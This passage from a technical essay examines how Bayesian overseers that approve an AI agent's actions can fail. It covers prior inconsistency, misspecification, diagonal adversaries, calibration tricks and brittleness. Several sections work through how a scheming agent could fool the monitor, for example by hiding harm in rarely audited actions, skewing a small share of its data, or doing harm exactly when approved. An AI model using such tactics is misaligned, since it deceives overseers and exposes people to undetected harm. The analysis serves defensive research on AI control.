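Their main example is the *location problem*. Each measurement equals an unknown number θ plus a random error. The error distribution is symmetric around zero, but its shape is otherwise unknown. The overseer needs one prior for θ, here a normal distribution, and another for the shape of the error distribution. The statistician S. R. Dalal had suggested a *Dirichlet process* for the shape. This standard prior over whole distributions has a base distribution, which is the best guess, and a concentration α, which is the number of observations that guess is worth. Diaconis and Freedman used a symmetric version whose base is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve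 with very heavy tails.

Suppose the true θ is 0 and the errors have a certain smooth, symmetric density with its highest peak in the middle and a smaller one on each side. Then the estimate of θ never settles. For large samples, it is close to some number γ about half the time and close to −γ the other half. The mean or median of the measurements would converge to 0.

The explanation lies in how the Dirichlet process treats new values. Every distribution it generates is discrete, so it leads one to expect exact repeats. Continuous data have no repeats, and the calculation treats each new value as a fresh draw from the base distribution. For the density in question, the overseer therefore ends up estimating θ more or less as if the errors were Cauchy. Its posterior for θ is approximately proportional to exp(−nH(θ)), where

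H(θ) = E log [1 + (X − θ)²]

is the average Cauchy log loss, up to a constant, when the center is at θ.

Diaconis and Freedman begin with errors that take only two values, +a and −a, with a greater than 1, and then smooth them into the three-peaked density. If a is 2, then H(0) is ln 5, while H reaches its minimum of ln 4 at θ = ±√3. A balanced sample of 100 measurements therefore favours each of the wrong values, √3 and −√3, over the true value of 0 by a factor of (5/4)¹⁰⁰, or about five billion. Which wrong value is favoured more depends on whether the sample contains more positive or more negative errors.

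The estimate is inconsistent only for certain shapes of the true error density. Diaconis and Freedman argue that it is consistent whenever that density rises to a single peak and then falls. Their companion paper, *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location* (1986), nonetheless calls the settings where inconsistency arises "relatively natural."

Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, gives a much simpler case, which he came across in real work while reviewing a paper. The analyst used a Dirichlet process and didn't want to commit to a value for α, so put a prior on it and let the data decide. With α fixed, the posterior estimate after N observations is

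α/(α + N) × (best guess) + N/(α + N) × (observed frequencies)

and the best guess fades as N grows. But if the data are continuous, there are no repeats, and the absence of repeats is evidence for a large α. The more data arrive, the more observations the best guess appears to be worth. The outcome depends on how quickly the prior on α falls off. In the following invented case, the true probability of harm is 7% and the best guess puts it at 0.1%:

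| Prior on α | What the posterior converges to | Final estimate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal (thin tail) | The truth | 7% |
| Exponential with rate 1 | About 68% truth and 32% best guess | 4.8% |
| Half-Cauchy (thick tail) | The best guess | 0.1% |

An overseer with a 5% limit would refuse in the first case and approve in the other two. The analyst whom Linero reviewed wanted to "express ignorance" about how much to trust the best guess. With the half-Cauchy prior, the overseer in effect ignores even unlimited data, though that prior might look like the most modest way to express such ignorance.

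### Schwartz's condition

In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz gave a condition that rules out all of these failures. It replaces ordinary neighborhoods of the truth P₀ with neighborhoods in KL divergence. For every ε greater than 0, the prior must satisfy

Prior{ P : D(P₀ ‖ P) < ε } > 0

In that case the truth is in the prior's *KL support*. If the observations are also i.i.d., the posterior converges to the truth, with neighborhoods defined as before.

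Theories within ε of the truth lose less than ε nats per observation on average, so their combined weight in Bayes' rule shrinks no faster than about exp(−εn). For theories outside a given neighborhood of the truth, there is a statistical test that tells them apart from it with an error that shrinks exponentially at some fixed rate. If ε is smaller than that rate, the nearby theories come to outweigh the distant ones, and *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* shows that the probability left on the distant theories falls exponentially fast.

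In the simplified example above, each near-copy gives zero probability to some outcome that can occur, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite, however closely it matches the truth elsewhere. The Dirichlet process also fails the condition, because the distributions it produces are discrete and give zero probability to nearly every value that a continuous distribution can produce.

Schwartz's theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes. The eventual exponential rate could be very slow, and it may begin only after a very large number of observations. The theorem guarantees that the overseer gets the probabilities of broad ranges of outcomes and the averages of smooth quantities right, but not that the density is right point by point, which statisticians usually measure by the *Hellinger distance*.

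Andrew Barron showed in 1988 that a Bayesian can put prior weight near the truth and still fail to converge on it. In his example, the truth is the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Half of the prior goes to a family of smooth densities that includes the uniform one, but with very little weight near it. The other half goes to striped densities, which divide the interval into 2N² equal pieces and equal 2 on half of the pieces and 0 on the rest. For any *n* observations, some densities with thin enough stripes equal 2 at every observation, so their likelihood is 2ⁿ times that of the truth. The total evidence for the striped densities shrinks only about as fast as 1/n, while the evidence for the smooth ones repeatedly falls below a constant times exp(−2√n). As a result, nearly all of the posterior repeatedly goes to striped densities, each of which assigns zero probability to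 half of the interval.

This matters less for an overseer that averages over its theories. Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, point out that the striped densities, weighted by their prior probabilities, average to exactly the uniform distribution. Such an overseer could predict well even while believing almost entirely in false theories. Tempering the posterior, so that the data count for less, avoids the problem altogether.

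Bariletto and Walker also ask what a failure like Barron's requires. Barron's example is still the only known one with the truth in the KL support, and it fails only when the truth is the uniform distribution. Bariletto and Walker study models in which the posterior concentrates on theories whose average advantage in likelihood over the truth is bounded. In these models, inconsistency requires the posterior to keep returning to theories that fit the data exponentially better than the truth does. If those theories fit better by a factor of about exp(γn), the prior must repeatedly give them a total weight of about exp(−γn), however narrow the range around γ. They conclude that nobody could build such a prior without already knowing the truth.

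That argument is good against accidental failure but weaker against an adversary. An adversary who knows the prior can choose a truth to match its weak point, so the failure no longer requires the statistician to know the truth. Against Barron's prior, the adversary would generate uniform data. The theorem still helps, because it shows how unusual a prior must be to have such a weak point. However, it covers only bounded models, which excludes some in common use, including nonparametric mixtures.

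### Getting one number wrong

An overseer mainly needs to know the probability of harm, not the whole distribution. A prior that is good for learning the whole distribution can be bad for learning that one number. James Robins and Yaacov Ritov published the standard example in 1997, and Ritov, Bickel and colleagues analyze it further in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*.

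Suppose an AI agent takes many actions, each described by features X. Auditors inspect each action with a known probability g(X), and the overseer learns whether an action did harm only if the auditors inspect it. The chance of harm, β(X), is unknown, and the overseer wants its average over all actions. Survey statisticians have a simple solution, the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*. Each harmful action the auditors find counts as 1/g(X) harmful actions, so one that had a 1 in 20 chance of inspection counts as twenty. Dividing the total by the number of actions gives an estimate that is right on average, whatever β is.

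Bayes' rule doesn't lead to this estimate. The inspection probabilities enter the likelihood only as factors that are the same under every theory about β, so they cancel. Unless the prior for β already depends on g, knowing g doesn't change the posterior. Ritov and colleagues show that without knowing g, the answer may be impossible to find.

In their proof, the features run along a line, which they cut into many small cells. One half of each cell has an inspection probability of 3/4 and the other half 1/4, in an unknown order. Under one theory, the chance of harm is 5/8 everywhere. Under a second theory, it equals the inspection probability, so it averages 1/2. In a randomly chosen cell, the chance that auditors inspect an action and find harm is 1/2 × 5/8 = 5/16 under the first theory. Under the second it is the average of (3/4)² and (1/4)², which is also 5/16. If no cell contains more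 than one action, no analysis can tell the theories apart without g. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which uses g, tells them apart easily.

An agent that wanted to look safe would put its harmful actions where the auditors seldom look. Suppose that it takes 10,000 actions, and that the auditors inspect each action in one half with probability 95% and each action in the other half with probability 5%. The heavily inspected half is harmless, and 20% of the actions in the other half do harm. The auditors inspect about 5,000 actions and find about 50 harmful ones, a rate of 1%. The true rate is 10%, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is also 10% (50 × 20 / 10,000). If the two kinds of action are finely mixed, so that each harmful action closely resembles many harmless ones, a Bayesian whose prior assumes that similar actions carry similar risks will estimate a rate near 1%.

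If the pattern is fixed, an overseer with a suitable prior would detect the difference after enough records. In the impossibility proof, the cells get smaller as the records accumulate. But an adversary can choose a pattern from the start that is too fine to detect with the number of records the overseer will ever have.

Ritov and colleagues do find priors that solve the problem. These priors make the expected chance of harm depend on the inspection probability, which gives a result close to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. They doubt that someone who treats the prior as a sincere statement of belief could accept such a prior. In their example, a university surveys its students to estimate how many are firstborn, and learning how it chose the sample gives no reason to change one's opinion about birth order. In oversight, however, an agent that knows the audit schedule has a motive to work around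 it. An overseer that takes adversaries seriously should therefore believe from the start that rarely inspected actions may be more dangerous.

The repair works for one number at a time. In another model, the unknown is a curve observed through random noise. Ritov and colleagues argue that a Bayesian with any single prior will be slow to learn some weighted average of the curve, although they can design a prior that works well for each average. An overseer with one fixed definition of harm could use a prior designed for it. But the Scientist AI Predictor is supposed to answer many questions from the same posterior, so its prior couldn't be designed for every one of them.

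### What an adversary would need

To exploit any of these failures, an adversary must know the prior well enough to find a truth for which it works badly, and must control the process that generates the data. Knowing the prior may be easy, since the overseer's developers would have to write it down and might publish it for others to check. An AI agent already controls the data through its own behavior, so it wouldn't have to alter the prior or falsify records.

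The usual reply is that well-chosen priors avoid the known examples, and for the simplest problems this is true. For distributions on the positive integers, Freedman suggested *tail-free* priors, which work like breaking a stick. The length of the first piece is the probability of 1, a piece of what remains is the probability of 2, and so on, with each break independent of the others. Such priors are consistent whatever the true distribution is. An analyst can specify opinions about the first thousand outcomes in almost any way and leave the rest to stick-breaking, so requiring consistency does very little to limit the opinions a prior can express.

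A prior can lose this protection when it becomes part of a larger model. Dirichlet priors on the integers are tail-free and consistent, but Diaconis and Freedman showed that a mixture of countably many of them can be inconsistent. In the location problem, the larger model adds only a single unknown number to a prior that works well for learning a distribution. An overseer for AI agents would combine a very large number of such parts, and the agents wouldn't produce the i.i.d. data that Schwartz's theorem requires.

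Diaconis and Freedman recommend a "what if" test for priors, in which one generates imaginary data from a possible truth, computes the posterior and checks whether it looks sensible. The test reveals the problem with Dalal's prior at once when the imaginary data come from the three-peaked density. Developers could use the same test to search for weak points before an adversary does, but they would miss any that their search didn't reach.

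A countable class of hypotheses, such as all computable theories, gives stronger protection. An overseer that gave every computable theory some weight would eventually learn the behavior of an adversary that is itself a computer program. How long this takes depends on the weight given to the truth. If the simplified prior above also gave the true distribution a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the truth would overtake Q after about 315 observations. If describing the truth took a megabyte and its weight were correspondingly small, this would take about 2.5 million observations. Until then, an overseer with a 5% limit on the chance of harm could go on approving actions whose true chance of harm was 32%.

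## What happens when the truth is not among the overseer's hypotheses?

Statisticians work with classes of hypotheses much smaller than the class of all computable theories, and these usually leave out the truth. Even then, the overseer's total log loss can't exceed that of any hypothesis in its class by more than the fixed budget. But *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) warns that when the truth is outside the class, the posterior can oscillate forever, the probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes can be wrong.

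### The closest hypothesis

When no hypothesis is true, Bayes' rule favors the ones with the lowest average log loss. These have the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and statisticians call the closest one the *KL projection* of the truth onto the class. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the set of closest hypotheses, which he named the *asymptotic carrier*. He also gave an example in which this set has several members and the posterior never converges. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970), he gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single hypothesis. Exponential models, which include the normal and Poisson distributions, meet these conditions under mild assumptions.

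Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to very large classes of hypotheses, given i.i.d. data and two main conditions. First, the prior must put enough weight near the closest hypothesis, just as Schwartz's condition requires weight near the truth. Second, the class must not be too complex, which means that a limited number of groups must cover the more distant hypotheses, and for each group a statistical test must be able to reject every member and every average of members.

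This can be good news. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that an analyst who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still learn the right curve through a set of data. But KL divergence measures the fit to everything the overseer observes, and harm may be a small part of that. Here is an invented case with three possible outcomes for each of an agent's actions:

| | Truth | Theory A | Theory B |
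|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes quickly, no harm | 45% | 75% | 49.5% |
| Finishes slowly, no harm | 45% | 15% | 49.5% |
| Does harm | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| KL divergence from the truth, in nats | 0 | 0.265 | 0.144 |

Theory A is exactly right about harm, but theory B is closer to the truth overall. After 1,000 actions, the evidence typically favors B by about 120 nats, or a factor of 10⁵². By then the record contains about 100 harmful actions, yet the overseer puts the chance of harm at 1% and approves the next action.

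An adversary could cause this without hiding anything. If the agent finished quickly 75% of the time and slowly 15% of the time, theory A would be exactly true and the overseer would come to favor it. The agent can discredit the theory that is right about its harmful work just by changing the pace of its harmless work.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but the overseer allows only two hypotheses, that heads has a probability of 1/4 or of 3/4. It starts with even odds. A head is three times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and a tail is three times as likely under the first. After H heads and T tails, the odds in favor of 3/4 are therefore

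3^(H − T)

Over 10,000 fair tosses, the difference H − T has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. A typical result is 5,050 of one side and 4,950 of the other. The odds are then 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1, in favor of one hypothesis, and which one it is depends on chance. There is about a 4% chance that neither hypothesis ends with a probability above 99%.

Both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, at 0.144 nats per toss, so more data won't make the overseer settle on either. The difference H − T is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often, so the overseer will keep swinging from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other, usually with longer and longer waits in between.

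An adversary who fixes 200 of the 10,000 tosses as heads gives heads an average lead of 200. The other 9,800 tosses give that lead a standard deviation of 99, so tails can catch up only if the lead falls about two standard deviations below its average. The overseer therefore ends up favoring 3/4 about 98% of the time. Controlling 2% of the data raises the expected share of heads from 50% to 51%. If heads stands for a harmless action and the overseer tolerates a risk of up to 30%, this is enough to win approval for an agent that does harm about half the time.

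Adding the true hypothesis, a fair coin, to the class would defeat the attack. Even with a prior weight of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it would typically end up more than 600 nats ahead of both wrong hypotheses. Small changes to the wrong hypotheses also matter. If the overseer had allowed 0.74 instead of 0.75, that hypothesis would have had about an 89% chance of winning without an adversary.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculated how fast this false confidence grows when the two hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.6. After 1,000 fair tosses, there is a 27% chance that neither hypothesis has a posterior above 99%. After a million tosses, the chance is 0.9%.

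They also compared the hypotheses 0.42 and 0.6. The posterior eventually favors 0.42, which is less wrong, but in their words the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable." After 1,000 tosses, the posterior for 0.6 is above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. It is above 99% in more than 1% of datasets at every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

Researchers who use Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees routinely get posterior probabilities near 100%, sometimes for conflicting trees when they change the model or the choice of species. Yang and Zhu suggest that comparing models that are all about equally wrong may be a major cause of this problem.

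### When the posterior avoids the best hypothesis

In the coin example, the posterior at least puts most of its weight on one of the closest hypotheses. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) presents a case in which the posterior puts most of its weight on much worse hypotheses for a long time.

The task was to predict a number Y from up to 50 other variables. Each hypothesis described Y as a weighted sum of the first *p* variables plus normally distributed noise, with *p* anywhere from 0 to 50. The priors were of widely used types. In truth, only the first four variables mattered, each with a weight of 0.1.

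In the control experiment, the noise had a variance of 1/40 everywhere, as the hypotheses assumed. In the misspecified experiment, each data point was one of two types, chosen by a fair coin flip. About half the points were trivially easy, with Y and all the variables exactly 0. The rest came from the same process as in the control, but with twice the noise variance. The average noise variance was therefore the same in both experiments, and so was the best hypothesis in the class, which had four variables, weights of 0.1 and a variance of 1/40. It is the closest to the truth in KL divergence, makes the best predictions and gives the correct value for its own average error. The class was wrong only in assuming equal noise everywhere.

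Grünwald and van Ommen averaged their results over 30 runs. In the control, standard Bayesian inference did very well by every measure. In the misspecified experiment, the posterior favored hypotheses with too many variables. Up to about 100 data points, its squared error was about three times the best achievable, and its predictions were less accurate than the posterior implied. It recovered with much more data, but recovery took longer when they raised the maximum number of variables from 50 to 100. They infer that with no maximum it might never recover. They haven't proved this, though Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that a similar failure is permanent in a more artificial problem.

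The overseer's total log loss can't be much worse than that of the best hypothesis, and in fact it was excellent, even though the posterior was spread over many hypotheses that are individually bad. This is possible because an average of many hypotheses can make predictions that none of them makes alone. Hypotheses with different weights on the variables agree at the easy points, where all the variables are 0, and disagree elsewhere. Their average is therefore narrow at the easy points and wide at the others, much like the true pattern of noise, which no single hypothesis in the class can reproduce.

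Developers who checked only the log loss of an overseer's predictions would see nothing wrong. The damage appears when the posterior is used for other purposes, such as estimating how large the error will be or deciding which variables matter, including which features of an action lead to harm.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data behave this way needs further study. An adversary might choose such data on purpose. For example, an agent could fill half its record with trivial but genuine tasks that always go perfectly. The easy points don't have to be exactly zero, since points with a small spread had the same effect on a smaller scale.

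The failure can't occur if the overseer's set of hypotheses is *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. For this problem, a convex set would have to include hypotheses whose noise is an arbitrary mixture of normal distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. They instead propose a repair called SafeBayes, which gives the data less weight relative to the prior.

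### Forecasts that an adversary can read

The obvious response to all these examples is to enlarge the overseer's hypothesis class, as Bengio and his group do for the Scientist AI Predictor. This helps when the world doesn't react to the overseer, but an adversary that reacts to the overseer's forecasts is harder to include in the class.

Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to mapping a road still under construction. If the builders can see the map and are determined to prove it wrong, no map will be accurate, no matter how many the mapmaker considers.

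The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar idea in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal formal method of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the argument. Take any forecaster that a computer program can run, and let it predict a sequence of zeros and ones. At each step, the adversary does the following:

1. It runs the forecaster's program on the sequence so far.
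2. It finds a symbol to which the forecaster gives a probability of 1/2 or less.
3. It produces that symbol.

Anyone with the program can predict this sequence perfectly, but the forecaster loses at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at every step. Suppose the forecaster is Bayesian and its class contains a perfect theory of the sequence with a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The forecaster's total loss could then never exceed 69.3 nats, but it passes that figure by the 101st symbol. The same contradiction arises for any positive weight, so the class can't contain a perfect theory. Mathematicians call this kind of construction *diagonalization*.

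Sterkenburg concludes that a forecaster cannot both learn every computable pattern and be computable itself, although both are reasonable demands. A Bayesian mixture over all computable theories meets the first demand, but no program can run it exactly, so no program can carry out this attack by simulating it. But any overseer that someone builds will be a program, and an agent with a copy of it could carry out the attack.

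Even the uncomputable ideal loses its protection if it announces its forecasts, because the agent can read them and do the opposite without calculating anything. The agent's behavior then depends on an uncomputable quantity, and no computable theory can predict it perfectly. This is true even though each party follows simple rules, because the agent's rule refers to the overseer's forecasts.

### Calibration

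Being *calibrated* is a more modest goal than predicting each event. A calibrated forecaster's 30% forecasts come true about 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that an ideal Bayesian is certain, under its own prior, that it will be calibrated. Like Doob's theorem, this result only covers sequences typical of that prior, and an adversary has no reason to produce one.

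In 1985 David Oakes showed that no forecasting rule is calibrated on every possible sequence. Dawid replied with a simple example in which the event happens when, and only when, the forecast is below 1/2, so every forecast is off by at least 1/2.

A version of this trick works against an overseer with a 5% limit. Suppose the overseer assumes that an agent has some constant but unknown chance of doing harm, and starts with a uniform prior over that chance. After *h* harmful actions out of *n*, exact updating gives the next action a probability of harm of

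(h + 1) / (n + 2)

The agent does harm whenever the overseer approves and does something harmless whenever the overseer refuses. The overseer first approves at the 20th action, when the formula gives 1/21, and then at every 20th action after that. After 10,000 actions it has recorded 500 harmful ones, a rate of 5%, and its recent forecasts are all very close to that rate. But the 500 harmful actions are exactly the ones it approved.

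An overseer could defend itself against this particular agent if its hypotheses included the theory that approval leads to harm. It would soon learn that the theory was true and refuse everything. A forecaster can't do this because it has to give some answer, but an overseer that refuses everything is useless. The defense also depends on someone having thought of the agent's rule, or on a hypothesis class broad enough to contain it.

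### Randomized forecasts

In 1998, the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a general reply to Oakes and Dawid. They showed that a forecaster that chooses its forecasts partly at random can, with probability close to 1, be calibrated on any sequence, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the forecaster's method and responds to everything that has happened so far.

Sergiu Hart suggested a short proof. Suppose the adversary must reveal the probability with which it will choose each outcome. The forecaster can report these probabilities, rounded to a whole percentage, and will be calibrated to within the rounding error if the game is long enough. By the *minimax theorem* of game theory, which side commits to its strategy first makes no difference in a finite game of this kind if both can randomize. So some randomized forecasting method must do just as well against every adversary,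 including one that knows the method.

This would be valuable to an overseer. If it approved only actions with a forecast probability of harm below 5%, then in the long run at most about 5% of approved actions would do harm, whatever the agent tried and even if none of the overseer's hypotheses were true.

The result assumes, however, that the adversary chooses each outcome before it sees the random draw. An agent that decides what to do after seeing the verdict breaks this assumption, because the verdict reveals which side of the limit the forecast fell on. The agent would have to commit before the verdict, for instance by submitting the exact program it wants to run. Even that may not be enough, since a fixed program can check whether someone has installed it and act accordingly.

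The forecaster must also see every outcome, including what a refused action would have done. Calibration is a weak standard, since a forecaster that always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated if it rains every other day. A guarantee about long-run frequencies is also of little use when one approval could be catastrophic. An overseer that used such a method would no longer be an ideal Bayesian, because its verdicts wouldn't follow from its posterior.

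### Agents that model each other

Putnam's adversary predicts a forecaster that knows nothing about the adversary, but in oversight each side may try to predict the other. Suppose that every day an agent hides a violation in one of two logs, and an auditor has time to check only one. In this game, called *matching pennies*, the auditor wins if they pick the same log, and the agent wins if they pick different ones. If each tries to predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation ever finishes.

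The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives positive prior probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a *grain of truth*. It is the realizability assumption applied to other players, and it is harder to satisfy because a player's best response to its beliefs about a class of strategies may lie outside that class. Adding the response to the class changes the beliefs, which may change the best response again.

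*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that when a Bayesian agent is part of the world it is predicting, changing its prior can change the truth it has to learn, whereas in ordinary learning the truth doesn't depend on the learner's prior.

Some small classes do contain a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a chosen round or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, some strategy in the class is a best response.

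Rich classes are much harder to find. John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, no class can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every randomized strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomized one gives at least some fixed probability.
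- Each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

### Reflective oracles

The best-known way around these results also uses randomness. In computability theory, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't answer itself. An ordinary oracle can't answer every question about programs that consult it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an oracle that can answer a certain kind of question about such programs.

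A reflective oracle answers whether the probability that a given program outputs A is above or below some number. It answers correctly unless the probability equals that number, in which case it may answer at random. If the program might run forever without an output, the oracle distributes the probability of that happening among the possible outputs.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output A with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs A with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle may answer at random only in this case, so there is no contradiction.

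Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy, along with best responses to beliefs about the class itself. Bayesian players who know the game and start from a suitable prior over this class eventually play almost as they would in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could gain by being the only one to change strategy. In the auditing game, if both sides care mainly about the present day, each ends up choosing its log roughly at random.

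The auditor then catches about half the violations. A grain of truth makes the auditor's probabilities accurate, but it doesn't make the auditor win. Accurate probabilities may be enough for an overseer that can refuse, since a 50% chance of undetected harm is a good reason to refuse.

Nachbar's result does not apply to the construction because some of the randomized strategies in the class have no deterministic counterpart there, which violates his condition about deterministic strategies. Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young identified another obstacle by showing that slight random changes to the players' rewards can stop the players from learning to predict each other. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both choices seem exactly equally good, and almost any change to the rewards breaks this equality. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only countably many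 possibilities, which rules out changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can then adjust the players' beliefs so that the two choices seem exactly equally good.

All the players must also share the same oracle, and no one could build it exactly. Wyeth and colleagues show that it is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that converges on the right answers, but in general nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents with reflective oracles need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs, which an ideal overseer does by definition but a real one won't.

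Wyeth and colleagues call their construction a "formal and general solution" to the grain-of-truth problem, but Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, say that finding a general and natural class remains an open problem despite this progress. Kosoy and Pathak study hypotheses that describe only part of the environment, so these hypotheses don't need to predict everything another agent does.

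For oversight, the shared oracle is the most doubtful assumption. It puts the overseer and the agent on equal terms, and an agent that wants to be unpredictable has no reason to keep to strategies the overseer can represent. Kosoy and Pathak argue that realizability works only when the learner is more expressive than its environment, and fails when the environment contains agents of similar or greater power. An overseer judging an AI system more capable than itself would face this situation.

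## Can nearly identical models give opposite verdicts?

Every model of a complicated world is wrong somewhere, so it matters how wrong a model can be before its conclusions become useless. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, proved that a model very close to the truth is not guaranteed to give nearly the right answer. For most Bayesian models of continuous data, there is another model, as close to the first as one likes, that leads to the opposite conclusion from the same data. They call this extreme sensitivity *brittleness*.

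### What counts as a small change

The result depends on how one measures the distance between models. Owhadi and colleagues use three measures:

- *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, note that if this distance is below one in a billion, it would take an absurd amount of data to tell the two apart.
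- *Prokhorov distance* is more forgiving. It also treats two distributions as close if one turns into the other when outcomes move by a tiny amount, as when a clock runs a microsecond fast.
- *Matched moments* compare priors by the averages they imply. The first *k* moments of a quantity X are the averages of X, X² and so on up to Xᵏ. Two priors count as similar if they express the same opinion about the first *k* moments.

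The theorem for the first two distances concerns measurements on a continuous scale, each recorded to within some resolution δ. Every model within a distance ε of the overseer's own gives a posterior estimate of some quantity, such as the probability of harm. The theorem assumes that the largest probability any hypothesis gives to any interval of size δ shrinks to zero as δ does, so no hypothesis can concentrate its probability at a point. Then, for every ε, however small, these estimates span at least the whole range of values possible under the prior once δ is small enough. This is true for any number of measurements, whatever their values.

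Suppose the overseer's hypotheses put the chance of harm anywhere from 0.1% to 60%. If the data are measured finely enough, one model close to the overseer's gives an estimate of about 0.1% and another gives about 60%. Giving every possibility some prior weight helps an overseer learn if its model is right, but here it only widens the range of estimates.

*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) proves a similar theorem for matched moments. In its main example, the overseer estimates the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. It fixes its prior for the first *k* moments, and its estimate before seeing any data is 1/2. If the measurements are precise enough, priors that agree on all of this can still lead to estimates anywhere between 0 and 1 after seeing the data, for any *k* and any number of measurements.

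"Fine enough" can be extremely fine. A companion paper by Owhadi and Scovel, *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), shows that for one natural choice of prior opinion and a single measurement, the highest estimate is at least

1 − 4e × (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k + 1))

where e is about 2.718. For this formula to guarantee an estimate of 0.9, δ must be about one in a million if *k* is 1, and about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ if *k* is 10. Brittleness may set in well before the formula guarantees it. But Owhadi and colleagues accept that at a fixed resolution, matching enough moments may prevent it.

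### A hypothesis written to fit the data

An invented example shows how such a small change can have a large effect. An overseer has 100 finely measured response times from an AI agent, all different. Its ordinary model assigns each observed value a probability of 10⁻³ and gives a 30% chance that the agent will do harm. Someone then adds the hypothesis that the agent is harmless and its response times can only be those 100 values, each equally likely.

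| | Ordinary model | Added hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | Almost 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability of each observed value | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
| Probability of all 100 values | 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| Prior weight × probability | 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 10⁻²⁰⁶ |
| Chance of harm | 30% | 0% |

The odds now favor the added hypothesis by about 10⁹⁴ to 1, and the overseer's estimate of harm falls from 30% to practically zero, even though adding the hypothesis changed the overseer's prior probability for any event by at most one in a million. The response times have no bearing on harm, so the odds would still have favored the hypothesis if it had included any other claim about harm.

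More precise measurement makes this worse. If the clock recorded three more digits, the ordinary model might give each value a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the odds would rise to 10³⁹⁴ to 1.

Removing probability from a model can change its verdict just as adding it can. In an example from Owhadi and colleagues, the data are a single measurement of 0.5, and the model has a parameter θ between 0 and 1. A higher θ means a higher average for the unknown distribution, and the posterior estimate of that average is 1/2. They then lower the density by a factor of a billion in a narrow notch around 0.5, for every θ below 0.999. This moves almost all of the posterior to values of θ above 0.999, and the estimate rises to close to 1. Narrowing the notch brings the two models even closer in total variation and has the same effect, as long as the measurement is precise enough to fall inside it.

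In both cases, someone chose the change after seeing the data, and a hypothesis written afterwards always beats the ordinary model. If they had to write down the 100 values in advance and the ordinary model were true, then by Ville's inequality the added hypothesis would have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching even odds.

A prior that favors short descriptions also gives some protection. There are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to pick 100 response times from 1,000 possible ones, so such a prior would give a typical list a weight of around 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Someone would have to set a weight of 10⁻⁶ by hand. Fitting the data better by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ couldn't offset a weight as small as 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

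### When small changes stay small

According to Owhadi and colleagues, Bayesian inference is robust if there are only finitely many possible outcomes, or if the prior leaves undetermined only finitely many features of the unknown distribution. They give the example of a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in ten tosses, the probability that it is the unfair coin is about 91%.

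Now suppose this person is slightly wrong about the bag. They think it holds 100 coins and that the ordinary ones are fair, but it holds 102 and the ordinary ones land heads 49% of the time. They will calculate 91.2%, and the right answer is 92.5%.

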